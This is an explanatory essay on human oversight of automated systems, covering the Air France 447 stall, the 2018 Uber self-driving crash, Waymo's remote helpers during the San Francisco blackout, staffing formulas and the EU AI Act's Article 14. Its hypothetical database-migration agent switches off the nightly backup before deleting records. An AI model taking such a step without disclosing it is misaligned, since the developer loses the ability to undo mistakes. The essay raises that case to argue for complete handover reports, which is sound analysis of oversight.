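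In a 2003 incident, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, but they responded to the stall warnings by pushing it down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Poor understanding of the original fault therefore can't explain the crash of Flight 447 by itself. An explanation must also account for the sustained climb and the lack of an effective response to the stall warning.

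Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that awareness differs from performance and that researchers can compare a person's awareness with the true state of the world. A person may perform well with poor awareness until something unexpected happens. Endsley made a related defence in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She developed the concept to improve displays and training, so she treats a finding of poor awareness as a reason to examine the system around the operator.

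They are right about the experiments, where researchers measure awareness separately from its results, but nobody measured it on Flight 447. The recordings provide some independent evidence, since the pilot's remark about speed and attempt to extend the speedbrakes suggest a specific misunderstanding. His silence about the stall warning is harder to interpret. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, and he may not have noticed the warning, or he may have heard it and thought it was false.

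An experiment using SAGAT, Endsley's freeze-and-question method, could test the explanation. The experimenters would give many crews the same failure without warning and stop the simulator after 20 seconds, before the aircraft stalled. They would ask the pilots whether the speed readings were reliable, whether the aircraft was climbing, whether it could stall and how fast it would be flying in half a minute. Then they would let the flight continue.

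If crews with low scores later stalled more often than equally skilled crews with high scores, poor awareness would help explain the stalls instead of just describing them. The case would be stronger if a message reading "airspeeds disagree" raised scores and prevented stalls. If the scores were unrelated to what happened next, the explanation would fail. Some crews would have to fly without the freeze, because the questions asked during it might alert pilots to the problem.

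BEA partly avoided the circularity by asking whether another crew in the same position would have responded in the same way. It broadly concluded that another crew would also have been surprised by the disconnection and would not have reacted to the first brief stall warnings, which points towards design and training. The answer is less clear for the long climb, which the earlier crews had avoided.

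French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 after finding errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link with the accident. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeal court thought they could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with probe icing and inadequate pilot training. A court can therefore accept that pilots misunderstood their situation without blaming them for it.

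### What pilots forget, and what they never learned

Long use of automation may also leave pilots less able to fly without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that separated physical skills from mental ones. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. A Flight Safety Foundation summary lists three conditions: automatic flight, manual control, and manual control using only basic instrument readings. The researchers tested each condition in three phases of flight and recorded how often pilots deviated significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

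The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. With everything switched off, they had to keep in mind where they were and where to go next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

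Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This fits Bainbridge's argument that knowledge fades without use, and suggests that supervisors may keep some of it by actively following what the machine does. But the sample was small, and the correlation doesn't show whether the wandering thoughts led to the worse performance or resulted from it.

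The results match only part of what happened on Flight 447. The pilots' failure to connect the bad speed readings with a procedure was a mental lapse of the kind Casner and colleagues found. The rough handling reflected a lack of training rather than a forgotten skill, because neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They also had few chances to practise on the job. In the 30 days before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but only two take-offs and one landing.

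The BEA recommended requiring pilots to practise manual flying near and during a stall regularly, including at high altitude. In 2013, largely in response to another stall accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in full stalls and in manual flight with unreliable speed readings. From 2016, European rules required airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from loss of control.

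These changes fill a clear gap, but pilots usually know what a simulator session will cover. The BEA noted that familiar scenarios give crews little experience of how surprise affects them. Airlines could vary when the fault appears and which messages accompany it, so that pilots learn to recognise the problem in forms they haven't rehearsed.

### What to hand over with control

When the autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded and the pilots had to take control of the aircraft. They also needed to know that the speed readings conflicted, that the stall protection was off, and which pitch and thrust would keep them safe. The computers had already detected the conflict and removed the protection, so they could have displayed both facts in a short message. Its position would have mattered, because the screen had room for only seven lines and its messages were changing quickly. Even a clear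 message might not have helped, since the pilots did not act on a recorded voice saying "stall".

A pilot or driver may have only seconds to take over, but a developer usually has longer when a software agent stops. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks her agent to move three years of old orders from the live database to cheaper storage, in 36 monthly batches. For each batch, the agent copies the records, compares the copy with the original and then deletes the original. The agent has switched off the nightly backup so that the two jobs don't interfere with each other. In batch 20, the copy has 212 fewer records than the original, so the agent stops.

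The message "Task stopped: validation error" would resemble the messages on Flight 447, because it reports a consequence and she would have to work out the rest. She might restart the whole job, or assume the copies are complete and delete the remaining originals by hand.

In a useful handover, the agent would tell her that it has copied, checked and deleted batches 1 to 19, that the originals in batch 20 are intact, and that it hasn't touched the other 16 batches. It would give the number of missing records and show her how to count them herself. If it suspects that someone changed the orders during the copying, it should label this as a guess. It should also tell her whether she can safely leave everything as it is while she investigates.

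Above all, she needs to know that the backup is off. Otherwise she may start making repairs believing she can undo a mistake, much as the pilot flying may have pulled back on the stick believing the aircraft could not stall. If the agent can safely turn the backup on again before stopping, it should do so and tell her.

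## Self-driving cars: the 2018 Uber crash and remote helpers for driverless fleets

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car gave its only warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. The pilots of Flight 447 had more than four minutes between the alarm that sounded when the autopilot switched off and the crash.

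Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera pointed at her.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
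|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to "other" and treats her as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2–2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6–2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
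| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but its software discarded its record of her past positions whenever it reclassified her. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stay still. When it kept one classification long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for something it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

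Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes too abruptly, the software waited one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her when the second began. After that, the car would brake if the collision was still avoidable. Otherwise, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

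Immediate braking would have made the collision much less violent, though it could not have stopped the car in the roughly 22 metres that remained. A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a slows to √(v² − 2ad) after a distance d. With v = 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), a = 7 metres per second squared and d = 22 metres, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 8 metres per second (18 mph). This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force.

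The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy and also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

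### The operator and her job

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but its records showed no interaction.

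An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator had shown that she could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes earlier, she took the wheel three seconds after one signaled that the automation was disengaging, but in the crash she had to notice the danger herself.

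Uber had made the operator's job harder. When she began training in 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and the other using a laptop to note unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. A second person looking at the laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but the operator would have found it harder to watch television next to a colleague.

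Supervisors could have seen the phone on the cabin video, but they rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, even though it usually reviewed footage only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, but it is a loose use of the term. Participants in the complacency experiments missed faults while doing other tasks the experimenters had given them. The driver had put her phone in place before the drive started,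 so if the car's reliability made her complacent, it did so on earlier shifts.

Nobody braked that night because the safety driver wasn't paying attention. One person's inattention was enough to cause the crash because Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled the factory braking system, and designed its own software to rely on the driver. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact, but that result is to be expected because Uber had just studied this particular crash.

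### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers usually need a few seconds to take over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

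Takeover times mostly run from a request to take over until the driver first brakes, steers or touches the controls. They are weak evidence of whether the driver understands the situation. The Tempe operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, which was fast by this measure but did not prevent the crash.

Drivers need several seconds to understand a traffic scene. *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placements improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver needs those speeds to predict where each car will be next.

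A driver can avoid one pedestrian without reconstructing the whole scene, so a warning of less than 20 seconds can be enough. But a driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may well swerve into a lane without knowing what is in it. A designer who gives drivers only enough warning to reach the controls is relying on the right response being obvious.

### What remote helpers do

The Tempe operator watched one car from inside it, whereas companies that run driverless cars now employ people in offices to help whole fleets. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this works, and most gave similar answers. The car drives itself and sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A helper looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests a path. The software can reject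 the advice.

The car therefore has to avoid sudden collisions without relying on a remote helper. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla gives its helpers more control, allowing them to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

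Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, has disclosed the most about staffing. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each helper answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool instead of watching particular cars. In its reply to Markey, Waymo adds that the software resolves most of its questions before a helper answers.

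Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 cars per helper, but this doesn't measure workload, because some of the cars are off the road at any moment and some of the 70 helpers specialise in emergencies such as collisions. Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies also refused to say how often their cars need help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 43 cars per helper is too many.

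The senator's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its helpers in the Philippines, partly because signals take longer to arrive. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from there and 150 from Waymo's American centres. That difference matters little when a whole exchange takes seconds and the car does its own emergency braking. Waiting for a helper to become free can cause a much longer delay.

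### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use a simple formula to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed it in the early 2000s and called the number fan-out:

N = 1 + (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes)

If a car can drive for 30 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one helper can handle N = 1 + 1,800/30 = 61 cars. After helping the first car, the helper has just enough time to help the other 60 before the first needs attention again. If the cars can drive for only five minutes between interventions, N falls to 1 + 300/30 = 11, and the same 61 cars need between five and six helpers.

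The formula can also be used to calculate how long each car must manage without help. For one person to help 43 cars at 30 seconds each, every car must manage for at least 21 minutes between requests. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who runs several software agents at once.

N is an upper limit, because a person handling N vehicles would be busy every second, with each request arriving just as the previous one ends. Real requests arrive irregularly, so cars sometimes have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, with one helper and random requests of varying length, the average wait before help begins is H × ρ/(1 − ρ), where H is the average length of an intervention and ρ is the fraction of the time the helper is busy. If interventions average 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the helper is busy half the time and four and a half minutes when the helper is busy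 90% of the time.

A shared pool like Waymo's shortens these waits because any free, qualified helper can take the next request. Pooling works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, since one city is often quiet while another is busy. It is much less effective when one event makes hundreds of cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area.

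The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March, reports that the cars crossed dark intersections with little trouble early in the blackout, but that requests built up as it continued into the evening.

In an example with invented numbers, 700 cars in one city share 70 helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car drives for half an hour between requests, so 12 helpers are enough on average. During a blackout, each car needs confirmation after every two minutes of driving. Each helper can then serve only five cars (N = 5), so the city needs 140 helpers, twice as many as it has.

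The 70 helpers can complete 140 interventions a minute, so each of the 700 cars gets help once every five minutes. In those five minutes, a car drives for two minutes, waits for two and a half and is helped for half a minute. A company that planned for the average day would have thought it had almost six times as many helpers as it needed.

The real situation was worse in one respect, because some robotaxis were blocking others and may have needed moving in a particular order, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A helper who clears one car to proceed achieves nothing if the car in front is still waiting for an answer. A system that treats each request separately may not show the helper that the two requests are connected.

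Emergency services had trouble getting through to Waymo too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The head of the city's emergency department said dispatchers had called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

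The number of cars that stopped is still unclear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo told the state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Local News Matters reports that more than 1,500 cars were stranded. That would be half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities, so the figure may count stops rather than cars. In a later filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. San Francisco told the regulator of three events that directly affected the fire department, but acknowledged that its records were incomplete.

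A shortage of helpers may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars use to contact helpers. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said poor local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later explanation focuses on the backlog, which is better documented. Hiring more helpers would not solve a connectivity problem, because a car without a signal cannot reach them.

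Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems only partly right, because although managers could have suspended the service sooner, the software's rule about when to seek confirmation had created the demand they couldn't meet.

Waymo has since changed that rule. Its director of product management said that in a regional blackout the company can now message the whole fleet so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The change is sensible if helpers almost always confirmed what the cars would have done anyway. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment,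 but it has not published how often a helper's answer changed what a car did.

The change deals with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake or a flood could produce a surge of different questions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and makes fewer cars available to passengers when the helpers are overloaded. This more general safeguard works only if the company acts early, because cars already on the road still need somewhere to stop. Waymo told the senator that a car that loses contact with its helpers can drive on and find a place to pull over. In December many of its cars stopped in traffic instead, perhaps because they were still connected and waiting for an answer.

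### Time to understand each scene

The fan-out formula depends on an accurate estimate of how long an intervention takes. If an experimenter measures the 30 seconds from the helper's first action, the figure leaves out the time the helper needed to understand the scene. If that takes another 20 seconds, N falls from 61 to 1 + 1,800/50, or 37. The effect on waiting is larger when many cars need help at once. In the blackout example, doubling each intervention to a minute would raise a car's wait from two and a half minutes to seven.

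Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested the effect of this omission in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, using a simulation in which one person managed several drones. When they included the time drones spent waiting for attention, the predicted number that one person could control fell by as much as 67%. The largest part of the waiting came from lost situational awareness, when the operator did not realise that a drone needed something. Waymo's cars avoid much of this delay by sending a request, but the helper hasn't followed the trip and must start from what the cameras show.

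Better displays might shorten that start. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated to show where nearby vehicles were converging on their own simulated car or drone. Adding the vest to the screens raised participants' ratings of their own awareness, and they did not report a greater workload. However, they also rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. They can't have known more about the whole scene without screens, so the ratings may reflect how easily they could locate the hazards.

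A company can also shorten interventions by getting its helpers to look less carefully. Waymo judges its helpers on both correctness and handling time. It withdraws a helper's certification immediately after a mistake, which should discourage haste. But someone has to discover the mistake first, and if most requests are routine, a hasty answer will usually be right.

The companies say their software provides a second check by rejecting unsafe advice. The senator's office, citing an NTSB investigation, says this check failed when a helper gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Software can reject a suggested path if the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But when a car requests help because it can't interpret what it has detected, it may have no good basis for rejecting the answer.

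## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Waymo decides for itself when its cars request human help and what the helper sees. For some other uses of AI, the European Union requires human oversight by law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this duty to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that employers use to choose staff, lenders use to assess credit and public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. An agent that tidies an online shop's database would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the developer's employer to have her check it. Several other countries have similar rules, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes them as less specific.

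### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

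Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do. A separate duty in Article 26(2) concerns the deployer's choice of people.

| Legal demand | What it gives the overseer |
|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Perception and comprehension, with a little projection, since noticing "unexpected performance" requires an expectation |
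| 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Comprehension of the overseer's own habits |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | Comprehension |
| 14(4)(d): decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act |
| 14(4)(e): intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Power to act |
| 26(2): the deployer assigns people with competence, training, authority and support | Comprehension and power to act |

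The list barely covers projection. A benefits officer may fully understand a fraud score and still not foresee that stopping a payment this week will make the claimant miss her rent. None of the five abilities includes foreseeing such consequences, though the Act's general aim of protecting fundamental rights might cover it.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because an officer can know about the tendency to over-rely on a machine and still do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it odd that the list singles out one bias when exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases matter too. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. If a clerk has mistyped a claimant's account number, the officer can interpret the resulting score correctly and still be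 misled.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for deployers. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, though representative data can still contain errors, such as a mistyped account number. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell people that they are subject to its use.

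Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them independently misses one false match in five, both will miss only one in 25. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake. Three members of the Vincennes crew similarly backed a false report of a descent, and it is not clear that they had checked it.

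The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

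Official guidance on what counts as effective oversight is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from them that a company can't avoid the high-risk category by putting a person in the process. Separate guidelines on the obligations were still to come, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In July, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still listed guidelines on the requirements as forthcoming.

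The German standards body published a draft European standard on human oversight on 7 August, open for public comment until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). It contains requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have complied with the law. But Sterz and colleagues point out that in a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

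Specialists have not agreed on how a court should do that. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where a legal scholar listed open questions, including when oversight is effective enough, how standards could clarify the duty, and how anyone could oversee more autonomous agents.

### A fraud score the officer can't judge

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score 10,000 claims for fraud, and 100 of the claims are fraudulent. The software flags 80 of these and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest claims. It classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but only 80 of the 575 flagged claims, or 14%, are fraudulent.

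The agency's reviewing officer has attended a course on the software's limits and knows the 14% figure, so he doesn't mistake a flagged claim's high score for proof. His screen shows the reasons for each score and a reminder about automation bias. He can override any score and halt the system if it behaves strangely. On a natural reading, this covers all five abilities in Article 14(4).

The officer opens a claim with a score of 87 out of 100. The main reason given is that the claimant shares a bank account with another claimant. The account belongs to her sister, who receives the money for her because the claimant has no account of her own. The officer's file doesn't show this. He has six minutes for each claim, and the agency's procedure doesn't let him contact claimants before he decides.

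He understands the score and can reject it, but he cannot tell whether this claim is one of the 80 fraudulent ones or one of the 495 honest ones. If he overrides half of the flagged claims at random, he will spare about 248 honest claimants and let about 40 fraudulent claims through, the same proportions as among all the flagged claims. He needs a second source of evidence, as did the Patriot operator who got no IFF answer from any track, and a phone call to the claimant might be enough.

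A lawyer for the claimant could argue that this oversight isn't "effective", or that six minutes and no phone aren't the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The argument seems right, but it depends on words the Act doesn't define.

Proving that the officer was biased would be harder still. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that showing an overseer deferred too much to a machine requires knowing what the correct decision would have been. People may dispute that in cases about fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Sometimes nobody learns what the correct decision was. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a system that scores job applicants from recorded interviews, where the main risk is that a score understates an applicant's suitability. A company that rejects such an applicant will never see how well they would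 have done the job.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works.

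Restricting only "solely" automated decisions is the weakest approach, because an agency can escape the rule by having someone approve each result without reviewing it. The AI Act avoids this loophole if the Commission's draft guidelines are adopted unchanged, because under them adding a person doesn't change a system's category.

Green argues that giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because they are poor at knowing when to use it. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, too often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

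"Meaningful" oversight usually means that people understand the algorithm, can disagree with it and weigh other information too. Green found evidence against relying on any of these. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them less able to spot its errors. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Even people who didn't simply defer to a risk score gave more weight to risk than they would have without it.

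Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it raises the same concerns about accuracy and due process that discretion was meant to settle.

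Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who deploy a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies that supplied the technology had chosen to deploy it, Green thinks they were more responsible than the people who used it.

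Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is substantial but more mixed than his conclusion implies. Many of the studies were laboratory experiments with members of the public. He also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. These workers were screening calls about possible neglect and had the caller's account as well as the score, which may explain why they did better than the benefits officer could.

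### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's research centre has since tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version used neither attribute.

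The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 had advice from the generic one. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times and received a pay-off that depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

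The warning made no visible difference, as participants followed the discriminatory AI about as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. So a supervisor can reject much of a machine's advice and still pass on its bias.

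The experiment is an imperfect test of Article 14 because the researchers paid participants to pick applicants who performed well, not to prevent discrimination, so the payment rewarded following the generic AI. An overseer with an explicit duty to protect applicants might behave differently. But real employers also reward performance, and in later interviews with 13 of the participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which appears in Article 14's list.

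The Commission's staff drew a conclusion close to Green's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls human oversight alone "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and recommends a wider system that checks both the AI and the people using it.

### One safeguard among several

Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those for data quality and accuracy. Langer and colleagues likewise describe oversight as dependent on other protections. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), sees a place for human judgment in both designing and monitoring a system.

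A weak check can be worth having as part of such a system. Suppose better data checks at the benefits agency would prevent half of the 495 false flags, leaving about 248. If officers then got enough information to catch a third of those, about 165 honest claimants would still lose their payments, which is bad but much better than 495. A modest reduction in errors can sometimes justify a tool that would otherwise do slightly more harm than good, so Green goes too far in arguing that a court that would not allow a tool without oversight has little reason to allow it with oversight.

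However, the benefit depends on the agency keeping its other checks. If managers skip the data checks because an officer will look at every flag anyway, 330 honest claimants lose their payments, twice as many. This is the false sense of security Green warned about, and the legal text can't prevent it. Even a highly skilled officer can't make a system acceptable if its purpose is unjust.

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell useful oversight from the empty kind. They propose that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

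- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it through, which requires staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The benefits officer has causal power as long as his overrides take effect. He lacks epistemic access, which includes all three levels of situational awareness. His self-control may fade by the fiftieth claim of the day because the work is dull. His intentions depend partly on his employer. If the agency judges him by how much money he recovers, or makes him write a report only when he overrides a score, he has a reason to accept doubtful scores. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about intentions, although its penalties encourage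 organisations to comply.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An officer who could not have known that a score was wrong is therefore not responsible for the harm, even if he clicked "approve". This supports Green's complaint about blame, although they want to improve human oversight and Green wants governments to stop relying on it.

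Sterz and colleagues offered the four conditions as a definition and did not test them. The conditions don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough for a particular job, so a court would still have to decide whether six minutes per claim is too little. But they would at least direct the court's attention to the officer's file and workload as well as the software's features.

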